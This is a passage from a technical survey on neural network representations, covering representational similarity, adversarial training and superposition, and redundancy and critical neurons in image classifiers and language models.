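Ziyin and Chuang prove that minimising this penalty among the optimal solutions gives deep linear networks the same hidden representation up to rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive different invertible linear transformations of the same inputs. For two-layer networks with label noise of equal strength in every output direction, their condition on the weights is the same, up to scale, as the one met by the solutions with the smallest representation norm.

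Without gradient noise, weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours solutions with the smallest weight norm. The similarity matrix of these solutions depends on the coordinates of the inputs, so networks that receive differently transformed data no longer match. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no penalty keeps w₂² − w₁² constant in the one-weight-per-layer network, so any initial imbalance between the layers persists. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue more generally that SGD's noise and finite steps break continuous symmetries, such as rescaling, but preserve discrete ones, such as flipping the signs of both weights.

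The proof concerns the minimisers of an approximate objective and does not show that SGD reaches them. It also assumes that the label noise is independent of the input. Real models are much less alike than the theorem would suggest. Ziyin and Chuang cite CKA scores of around 0.2, where perfect alignment gives 1.

### Elephants and noise in ReLU networks

Nobody has a full description of the optimal solutions of nonlinear networks, even two-layer ones. Braun and colleagues therefore ran experiments on MNIST, using ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units.

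A network trained from small initial weights learned a task-specific representation. Its weights were then optimised so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a square table, formed a picture of two elephants. A constraint kept the predicted class of every training image unchanged.

This constraint is much weaker than preserving the function. The ten class scores can change as long as the same class scores highest, and the network can behave differently on images outside the training set. But the researchers also obtained a task-agnostic similarity matrix using only changes that preserve the function exactly, so the freedom does not come entirely from the weaker constraint.

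They then compared eight trained networks with altered versions of each. Three alterations preserve the output for every possible input. The fourth adds weights that respond only to input directions absent from the training data, so it preserves the output on the training images but not necessarily elsewhere. The table shows how each alteration changed the test error under noise.

| Alteration | Under input noise | Under weight noise |
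|---|---|---|
| Rescale hidden units and compensate in the readout | same | higher |
| Add units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | same | higher |
| Duplicate units and halve their outgoing weights | same | higher, but less so |
| Add responses to unobserved input directions | higher | same |

The first three results for input noise were inevitable because two networks that compute the same function give the same output for any image, noisy or clean. The weight-noise results are more informative because they show that expanding a representation noticeably harms a nonlinear network when its weights are noisy. An added unit is harmless while its outgoing weights are exactly zero, but noise in those weights lets its arbitrary activations affect the output. Duplicated units do better because some of the noise averages out.

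The researchers built these variants by hand. The experiment shows that particular expanded networks are fragile under weight noise, but not that training with weight noise would make a ReLU network's similarity matrix unique.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that symmetries in the inputs can give nonlinear networks many functionally equivalent representations with different similarity matrices. These range from codes that separate the underlying variables to codes that mix them as much as possible. The minimum-norm linear solutions do not have this freedom. In nonlinear networks, SGD or a penalty on activity can produce sparse codes that keep drifting among these arrangements, which makes the similarity matrix drift too.

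### Does similar representation imply similar function?

Braun and colleagues conclude that networks can have similar representations without similar functions, and vice versa. Almudévar and Ortega prove that similar representations imply similar functions. The two results are compatible because they use different definitions.

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks. They call them representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. In their setting, the input determines the correct answer, so representationally similar representations are also functionally similar.

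A decoder may be unable to extract all the information in a representation, so Almudévar and Ortega count only **usable information**, which is the information that a chosen family of maps can extract. They measure it by model stitching, which takes two networks, keeps the second network's readout fixed, and trains a map, called a stitcher, from the first network's hidden layer into that readout. If the best stitcher gives a higher loss than the second network's own hidden layer, the difference is the usable information that the first representation lacks. The test has to run in both directions because one layer may contain everything in the other and more.

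Braun and colleagues instead compare the functions that the networks compute, with each readout fixed and no stitcher. The table illustrates the difference with four small networks that receive two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Network A has one hidden unit equal to x₁ and outputs it unchanged, and the table compares the others with A. The last two columns use Almudévar and Ortega's definitions, with affine stitchers and the task of recovering x₁.

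| Network | Same output as A? | Same similarity matrix as A? | Functionally similar to A? | Representationally similar to A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: h = x₁, y = −h | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C: h = 100x₁, y = h/100 | yes | no, 10,000 times larger | yes | yes |
| D: h = (x₁, x₂), y = h₁ | yes | no | yes | no |

Network B explains the apparent conflict. Its hidden layer is identical to A's but its output is the opposite, so Braun and colleagues would say the two networks have similar representations but different functions. Almudévar and Ortega would call the networks functionally similar because either hidden layer could support either output.

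The definitions of representational similarity also differ on network C, because an affine map can undo the rescaling. Both accounts agree about D, which performs the same task but retains extra information. A's hidden layer can be reconstructed from D's, but not the other way round. Braun and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they used linear regression to predict one linear network's hidden layer from another's. For networks with the same function, task-agnostic representations predicted task-specific ones well, but the reverse predictions were poor because task-specific representations discard irrelevant inputs.

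Common similarity scores are closer to the version with a refitted readout. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several of them measure the average agreement, over many possible targets, between linear decoders fitted separately to the two representations. A high score therefore describes what linear decoders could recover from the two layers, but the networks' own readouts may use that information differently.

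Refitting needs limits too. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that a stitcher must be flexible enough to translate between layers without giving the combined network more capacity than its two halves. With extra capacity, the stitcher might do part of the task itself.

Almudévar and Ortega tested their claim on the vision models described earlier. The probability that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as the measured representational similarity of the two layers approached 1. Many pairs of layers with low similarity also produced stitched networks that kept this much accuracy. All the models were supervised image classifiers, and the researchers stitched convolutional networks only to convolutional networks and fully connected networks only to fully connected ones.

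The theorem requires one representation to reconstruct the other perfectly, so a score of 0.9999 is not enough. For example, if one hidden layer is (100u, v) and another is (100u, 0), where u and v are independent and have equal variance, each layer can linearly reconstruct at least 99.99% of the other's variance. But the sign of v can be read from the first layer, while predictions of it from the second are no better than chance.

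## What training for robust outputs does to hidden features

Training a network to have robust outputs might also stabilise its hidden layers, although a robust output does not guarantee that they are stable. The usual way to train for robust outputs is to attack the network throughout training and adjust its weights until the attacks stop working.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over labelled examples (x, y). **Adversarial training** minimises the average loss on the worst version of each example within a distance ε:

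min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner problem is to find a disturbance δ to the input, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program uses an attack to approximate the solution. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and returns to the nearest permitted image whenever a step goes outside the permitted range. The program then updates the weights on the attacked images and runs a new attack on the updated network.

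In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against seven-step PGD attacks, which could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3 (pixel values run from 0 to 1). Attacks of that size cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.1% and the robust one's from 57.9% to 35.2%. A better attack might lower the last figure further, so it is not a certified accuracy.

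The adversarial training objective depends only on the network's output, so it does not rule out a hidden layer like the sine network's. Adversarial training can still change the hidden layers, because the trained network computes a different function and because the optimiser may be more likely to find some ways of computing that function than others. Experiments are needed to determine whether these changes make the hidden layers more stable.

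### Making one image's representation imitate another's

Early attacks aimed only to change the predicted class. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) attacked a hidden layer instead. They altered a source image so that its hidden representation came as close as possible to that of an unrelated guide image. They limited how much each pixel could change, usually to 10 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see.

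The main test used CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and its second-to-last layer of 4,096 units. CaffeNet assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 of 100 random pairs, and never to the source's class. The table shows how much of the original distance between source and guide remained after the attack, for the trained network and one with random weights.

| Layer | Weights | Limit of 5 levels | Limit of 10 levels | Limit of 25 levels |
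|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Second convolution | random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Second-to-last | trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Second-to-last | random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The deeper layer was much easier to manipulate. The attack also worked on networks with random weights, so Sabour and colleagues suspected that the architecture was partly responsible. The attack was less reliable on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it sometimes required changes large enough to leave visible traces of the guide image.

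The experiment shows that an attack can place an image's hidden representation among those of ordinary photographs, rather than just push the image across a decision boundary. In 71% of the pairs tested on CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in the hidden layer. These networks had unstable outputs as well as unstable hidden layers, so the experiment does not show that a representation can change while the output stays steady.

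### Inverting robust features

Engstrom and colleagues did the same kind of matching on adversarially trained networks, but with practically no limit on how much the image could change. They started from a photograph or pure noise and adjusted it until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of a target photograph.

The result usually still looked like the starting image with an ordinary network, but it looked like the target with a robust one, even when the target's class was not in the training data. Increasing a single unit's activation also produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, without the smoothing that such pictures normally need.

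They then limited how far the altered image could be from the starting image. The ordinary network's representation came close to the target's under a small limit, while the robust network's did so only when the limit was much larger than the ε used in training.

This is more than the training objective required. The main experiments used nine broad classes, so the readout could have ignored more than 2,000 of the hidden layer's 2,048 dimensions. If small input changes had moved the representation freely in those directions, it should have been easier to match the target's representation with such changes.

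But the test measures only how close the representation comes to one chosen target. The representation could move far in another direction without reaching that target. The claim that inverted images resemble their targets also rests mostly on visual inspection.

Later work gives reason to be cautious about those appearances. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image until its representation in a robust network matched that of another image, then gave it the other image's label. If the altered images contained only robust features, ordinary training on them should produce a robust network. Under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the resulting network was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.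 Crawford and colleagues conclude that the images still contain non-robust features, meaning patterns that help predict the class but that a small disturbance can reverse.

### How small interferences add up

Superposition, the use of overlapping directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, offers an explanation of both the attacks and the effect of adversarial training. Suppose that 50 features each have a direction whose inner product with a target feature's direction is 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target's reading. Raising all 50 adds

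50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25.

If the next layer ignores readings below 0.2, the attack makes it respond to a feature that is absent from the input. Random noise of the same size rarely does this, so a network can tolerate noise but fail under attack. If each of the 50 features rises or falls by 0.05 at random, most of the contributions cancel and the total is typically about 0.035.

The attack's efficiency depends on how the change to the input is measured. If the limit is on the change to any one feature, raising the target directly adds only 0.05, a fifth of what the indirect attack adds. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the 50 changes have a combined length of 0.35, and a direct change of that length would add 0.35 to the target, more than the indirect attack does. Under this second limit, the indirect attack is more efficient only when more than 100 features overlap with the target this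 much. The indirect attack also appeals to an attacker because the input still doesn't contain the target feature, so the correct answer stays the same.

Gorton and Lewis add that the errors can compound, because false readings in one layer are inputs to the next. A single linear sum probably doesn't fully explain the errors. When Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet with a linear approximation around the source image, their attack could close only about a fifth of the distance to the guide.

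### Testing the link in both directions

Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then recover them. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was present, and attacked each network with perturbations whose length was a tenth of the average input's. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability around the point where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. A ReLU removes the negative interference within these pairs.

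Changing how often features occur also changes the data, which complicates the comparison. A second experiment avoided this by adversarially training networks on the same data as their ordinary counterparts. The robust networks had fewer features per dimension, and the one the researchers examined in detail had about half the average interference. In toy models, then, superposition makes networks less robust, and training for robustness also reduces superposition.

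In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of networks with four levels of adversarial training. For any given number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. That is plausible, but reconstruction would also improve if each image activated fewer features, even if the total number of features and their overlaps stayed the same.

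The average number of autoencoder features active in ResNet18's last stage rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, as expected if attacks work through many features at once. Under FGSM the average was 128, so that attack must work differently or have little effect on the features in that stage.

Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network drop features. The experiment used the same kind of toy model, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while the ordinary networks kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

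The set-up makes this outcome rather likely. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, while the attack was a tenth as long as the average input, which works out to about 0.9 or more. That is several times the size needed to erase or fake any weak feature, and a network gains little by representing such an unreliable feature. The four sparsity levels also came from the range where adversarial training was already known to remove more features.

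*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training of image classifiers with a large perturbation bound ε tends to eliminate features that several classes share. If adversarial training stabilises a hidden layer partly by removing information from it, the layer becomes less useful for tasks that need that information.

### The arrangement of features matters too

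*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear network whose inputs are amounts of evidence for different classes. The network has to pass this evidence through a narrow hidden layer and identify the class with the most evidence.

An example with four classes in two dimensions shows the weakness. Classes A and C point in opposite directions, as do B and D, at right angles to A and C. The score for A is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and the score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. If the evidence for A, B, C and D is 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, the network correctly chooses A. Raising the evidence for C to 0.2 lowers A's score to 0.8, below B's 0.9, so the network switches to B even though A still has the most evidence.

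Three classes in two dimensions can avoid the problem. With arrows at 120 degrees to each other, A's score minus B's is 1.5 times the difference in their evidence, whatever the evidence for C, so the network always ranks the classes correctly. Superposition therefore creates this vulnerability only in some arrangements, which fits the dip that Gorton and Lewis found for opposite pairs. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that the number of dimensions alone does not determine which attacks succeed.

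When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, PGD found perturbations that closely matched the predicted best attack, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted attack is the gradient of the gap between two class scores, which PGD would roughly follow with or without superposition.

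The geometry also explained when an attack on one network worked on another. Transferred attacks succeeded 5% of the time when the input features were independent, because each network then arranged its classes differently. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The researchers then inserted a bottleneck before the final layer of vision transformers and used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Part of the 0.89 correlation is unavoidable, because ten scores that all depend on two numbers can't vary independently. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a bottleneck, raising the correlation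 from 0.14 to 0.79 as it reduced the effective dimension of the representation from 29 to 6.

These experiments changed the geometry and measured the effect on attacks, but did not test how adversarial training changes the geometry. Stevinson and colleagues also say that superposition is enough to make their models vulnerable, but that they have not shown it to be necessary, since an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation.

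Adversarial attacks do seem to exploit several different weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues built attacks that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. When the attack images went through the random flips, crops and colour changes used in training, the network gave the correct answer for 86% of them, compared with under 5% of images from ordinary PGD attacks. Adversarial training protected against both kinds of attack, so reduced superposition may not explain all of its benefits.

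### How far robust networks' hidden layers still move

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, directly measured how far attacks move hidden representations. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images, three of them normally and the other 45 each against one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths. They compared the representations of clean and attacked test images in the 64-unit second-to-last layer. Their displacement measure is the average distance an attack moves a representation, divided by the median distance between the representations of two clean images.

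One study reports that accuracy and displacement can rank defences in opposite orders. One group of networks lost the least accuracy under the attack used to train it, but had the largest average displacement across all three attacks. Most of this disagreement comes from unequal tests, because that group's own attack moved only the most sensitive pixel by the full amount. At the second-highest strength, it changed images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.32, compared with 1.33 for FGSM.

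Under the same attack, the two measures agree on the order. The table gives results for FGSM at the highest strength.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Scaled to the most sensitive pixel | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

In all 45 comparisons, this layer's features moved no more in the adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary ones. Training for robust outputs made the layer more stable, but not in proportion to the gain in accuracy.

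The hidden activations of FGSM-trained networks still moved under attack. At the second-highest strength, FGSM reduced these networks' accuracy from 90.7% to 72.1% and moved the 64 activations by an average of 14.5% of the typical distance between two images. This average includes images whose predicted class changed, but if only the 18.6% of images behind the drop in accuracy had moved, they would have had to move by an average of 78% of that distance. Ordinary networks moved by less than 30% on average under the same attack, even though they lost 59.7 points of accuracy. Many representations in the FGSM-trained networks therefore very likely moved noticeably while the prediction stayed correct.

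Whether that movement is large depends on the measure, as it did in the two-unit network. Ismalej and colleagues took most of their measurements, including those in the table, after compressing the activations into three dimensions. In the ordinary networks at the second-highest strength of FGSM, only 25% of attacked images still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours in the compressed space, compared with 87% in the original space of 64 activations.

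Measuring a single layer can also be misleading about the rest of the network. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) found that an attack's effect can grow mainly at a few transitions between layers, so the result depends on which side of a transition one measures. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) compared every layer of Elastic DL with the less robust standard version. Attacks changed Elastic DL's hidden layers much less, and the difference was largest in the deeper layers.

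## Redundant units and the loss of neurons

Adversarial attacks change the input, but a network can also lose some of its own units when a chip fails or a researcher ablates them. The output may survive because of **redundancy**, which means that several units carry the same information, so the network can do without some of them. A network can have redundancy without smoothness, and vice versa.

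### One unit or a hundred copies

Suppose a network has one input, x, and one hidden unit, which passes x on with an outgoing weight of 1. A second network has 100 copies of this unit, each with an outgoing weight of 0.01. Both networks output x.

| | One unit of weight 1 | 100 copies of weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant with respect to the input | 1 | 1 |
| Output after losing one unit | 0 | 0.99x |
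| Output after losing five units | – | 0.95x |
| Output variance from independent noise of variance σ² in each unit | σ² | σ²/100 |
| Output variance from noise of variance σ² shared by all units | σ² | σ² |

The copies reduce independent noise because their errors partly cancel. Each copy adds a variance of 0.01²σ² to the output, so 100 copies add σ²/100. If every copy has the same error ε, nothing cancels, and the output is off by 100 × 0.01 × ε = ε. If the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, the output variance is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100). With ρ = 0.1 this is 0.109σ², and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.1σ².

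A disturbance to the input reaches every copy alike, so it acts as shared noise. This is why duplication leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged.

Duplication also does not reduce the average damage from random failures. If each unit has a 5% chance of failing, both networks lose 5% of their output on average. The first network loses either nothing or everything, while the second usually loses between 3% and 7%.

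### Forward error propagation

Real networks rarely contain exact copies of a neuron, and an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) bounds the resulting error in the output with a quantity called **forward error propagation**, or Fep.

Let the network have L hidden layers. Layer l has N_l units, of which f_l fail. The activation function has Lipschitz constant K. Let w_l be the largest absolute weight into layer l, counting the output as layer L+1. Suppose the activation of each failed unit differs from its correct value by at most C.

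If only units in layer l fail, a unit in the next layer receives f_l weighted inputs that are each wrong by at most w_{l+1}C. Its weighted sum is therefore off by at most f_l w_{l+1} C, and its activation by at most K times as much. All N_{l+1} units in that layer may be wrong by this amount, and they all feed the layer after. Each further hidden layer multiplies the error by at most the product of K, the largest weight and the number of units that pass the error on. The output is a plain weighted sum, so the last step has no factor K.

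If several layers contain failures, their errors add up. A failed unit no longer responds to its input, so only the N − f working units in a layer pass earlier errors on. The result is

Fep = C · Σ_l f_l · K^(L−l) · w_{L+1} · Π_{l′} (N_{l′} − f_{l′}) w_{l′},

where l runs over all the hidden layers and l′ runs over the hidden layers after l.

A small example is a network with two hidden layers of ten sigmoid units each, where the weights are at most 0.2 into the second layer and at most 0.1 into the output. For the sigmoid, K = 1/4. Its activation lies between 0 and 1, so when a unit goes silent, the error in its output is at most 1.

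| Failed units | Error bound if they go silent (C = 1) | Error bound if they are off by up to 10 (C = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One in the first layer | 0.25 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 |
| One in the second layer | 0.1 | 1 |
| One in each | 0.145 | 1.45 |

The first-layer failure does less harm here because the second layer multiplies the error by at most 0.25 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.5. With weights of up to 0.8, the factor would be 2, and ten such layers could magnify an error about a thousandfold. More depth can therefore make early failures more serious if this factor is above 1, or less serious if it is below 1.

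A network can tolerate failures if it is more accurate than the task requires. If the intact network is within 0.02 of the target function and the task allows an error of 0.14, the network can lose one unit in either layer, but the bound does not guarantee that it can lose one in each. Duplicating every hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights halves the bound for a single failure, so the network can lose twice as many units, the same fraction as before.

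A failed unit can do more harm by sending an arbitrary value than by going silent. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call this a Byzantine failure, a term from distributed computing. If that value is unbounded, no network can tolerate even one such unit with a direct, non-zero weight to the output. In the network with 100 copies, a single copy stuck at 1,000 adds about 10 to the output because the readout computes a weighted sum. The median of the copies would hardly change.

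The paper defines C as a limit on the value that a failed unit sends, but the bound requires a limit on the deviation from the correct value. For example, a unit that sends −C when it should send 1 is off by C + 1. ReLU units have no maximum activation, so the deviation has no fixed limit even when a failed unit sends 0, and C has to be based on the largest activation that the relevant inputs produce.

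Fep does not include the weights from the input to the first hidden layer, so multiplying them by 1,000 can make a sigmoid network far more sensitive to its input without changing its guaranteed tolerance of failures. Conversely, the network with a single hidden unit is smooth but fails if it loses that unit.

Fep assumes the worst choice of failed units and the worst input. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) point out that there are too many cases to check directly. A chip with 150 units can lose 50 of them in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways. For random failures, they replace the largest weights in the formula with average ones, which gives a less pessimistic estimate. In their experiments, networks with small, evenly spread weights were the most robust. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui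 and colleagues (2019) derive a bound for small random failures when neighbouring units behave similarly, and use it to design a training penalty that makes networks more fault-tolerant.

### Random subsets of a wide layer

Ordinary training can produce redundancy without any such penalty. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer of an image classifier and set the rest to zero, without retraining. They tried 500 random groups of each size.

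Above a certain size, almost any group of units could classify nearly all the training images correctly. The threshold was about 50 of 512 units for telling odd from even MNIST digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. A linear map could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly from such a group, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones, although the units within a group need not be copies of one another.

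Larger groups made fewer errors on new images. Their excess error over an ensemble of 20 wide networks fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of group size. Averaging independent noise reduces its standard deviation in the same proportion, so averaging 100 copies reduces it tenfold.

The experiment also shows that predictions can remain stable when the hidden representation changes greatly. Keeping 100 random units out of 512 sets about 80% of the activations to zero, which moves the representation by roughly 90% of its length, but the network still almost always classifies training images correctly.

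Clones formed only with weight decay, and only once the network had fitted its training data perfectly. A ResNet50 that still misclassified about 8% of its ImageNet training images had no clones, even with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) later found redundancy in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, but they used a more lenient test. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, they trained a new linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on a random 20% of the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. They call this **diffuse redundancy** because nearly any random subset works if it is large enough.

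Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier, so their experiment shows that the subset retains the information, but not that the original network would still work without the other 80% of the layer.

How many units a network can lose also depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues kept 90% of the full layer's accuracy after dropping 90% of the ResNet50 units for CIFAR-10, half for CIFAR-100 and only 20% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. An adversarially trained ResNet50 was more redundant than an ordinary one. The redundancy almost disappeared when the researchers trained a network with only eight units in that layer. Dropping units also reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes, so average accuracy can stay high while some classes have large losses.

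More recent tests on text embeddings, the vectors that summarise whole texts, have given similar results, though models differ greatly. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) describes an experiment by Takeshita and co-workers in which randomly removing up to half of the dimensions did little harm to search or classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two models lost very little classification accuracy when their embeddings were cut to eight dimensions, 0.2% of the original number. Another model, E5-large, lost about 13 points even with 128 dimensions left.

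### Three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model

These results all concern a network's final representation. Elsewhere in a language model, a few particular units can be indispensable. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for such **critical neurons**. They added noise to the embedded input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, then zeroed them one by one from the top of the ranking until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 10 corresponds to an even choice between ten tokens.

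The search needed between 3 and 45 neurons per model. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 10.23 to about 22,400 and reduced all seven benchmark scores to zero. Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in the much smaller Gemma-7B, though the paper's summary attributes that rise to a 72-billion-parameter model. Zeroing neurons at random did far less damage. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, perplexity rose only gradually as the researchers zeroed up to 1,000 of them.

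Most of the critical neurons were outputs of the matrix that writes a feed-forward network's result to the residual stream. Each of these neurons is one coordinate of that result and combines the contributions of thousands of ordinary units, so losing one is a larger change than losing an ordinary unit.

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion through a different search. They looked for neurons that were highly active on four unrelated prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual questions. The table shows the effect of zeroing these neurons or an equal number of random ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems.

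| Model | Neurons zeroed | MMLU accuracy | MATH500 accuracy | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| | 90 chosen | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| | 90 random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 82.1% | 94.2% | 15.7 |
| | 126 chosen | 0% | 0% | 19.5 |
| | 126 random | 82.4% | 63.8% | 17.2 |

An accuracy of zero is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test, so the damaged models probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. Losing the chosen neurons raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity only moderately, which suggests that the model kept much of its ability to predict text. Losing random neurons sometimes did harm too, and lowered the same model's mathematics score by 30 points.

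The two papers count neurons differently, so their percentages are not comparable. Ji and colleagues count about 1.2 million neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the fraction that Qin and colleagues give for Llama-3-8B implies more than 200 million.

Even single weights can be critical. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment that sets a few specific weights to zero, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five models tested. In OLMo-7B, perplexity increased from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so the measured damage depends on the test. In five other models, the researchers found no measurable effect when they chose weights by size alone.

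Activation size is also a poor guide to the importance of whole coordinates in a hidden representation. According to *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing the coordinate with the largest activations made LLaDA-8B produce only repetitive text, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only slightly.

### How both results can be true

The average effect of losing random units depends on the average contribution of a unit, while the effect of removing the most important units depends on the largest contributions. Suppose that 501 units add up to an output of 1, with one unit contributing 0.5 and the other 500 contributing 0.001 each. Losing five random units lowers the output by 0.005 in 99% of cases, but losing the five largest contributors lowers it by 0.504. If all 501 units contributed equally, losing any five would lower the output by about 0.01. This is also the average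 drop from losing five random units in the uneven network, so an experiment that reports only the average would give the same result for both networks.

Small random samples also rarely include a critical unit. In the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a random sample of 90 neurons out of 1.2 million would include, on average, only 0.0065 of the 90 chosen neurons. The random control shows that most neurons are dispensable in small numbers, but it hardly tests what happens when a critical one fails by chance.

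Critical units can also be redundant among themselves. Qin and colleagues zeroed every subset of the four critical neurons that they had found in each of two small Llama models:

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
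| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The search guaranteed part of this pattern. It stopped at the first neuron whose loss took perplexity past the threshold, so losing only the first three neurons on the list could not have caused a collapse. Losing any other set of three also caused no collapse, which the search did not guarantee.

A unit that saturates would produce the same sudden drop. If four units each send 1 to a later unit that computes min(sum, 1), the later unit outputs 1 until all four are removed, when it outputs 0. Near the normal activations, its slope with respect to each of the four is zero, so a method that ranks units by their gradients would miss them. Qin and colleagues found that zeroing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by gradient caused only modest damage, but this does not establish that saturation is the cause.

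Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found both redundant and irreplaceable units in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons, each in a different layer, help the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six greatly changed the prediction (median KL divergence 4.99), while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

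To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers and tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts. With all six active, the mean divergence from the intact model was 0.06, and removing any one left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the two most important raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. They call this "redundant voting". Because the neurons are in different layers, some of the tolerance may come from self-repair, in which later neurons change their behaviour after an earlier one fails.

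Another group of neurons, which copies names from earlier in the text, had no such protection. Removing one neuron from this group raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

It is less clear why models concentrate so much importance in a few places. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces one case to a single neuron in the first feed-forward layer. The first token of a text activates this neuron very strongly, and its outgoing weights are close to zero except for a few large ones, so it writes huge values to a few coordinates of the residual stream.

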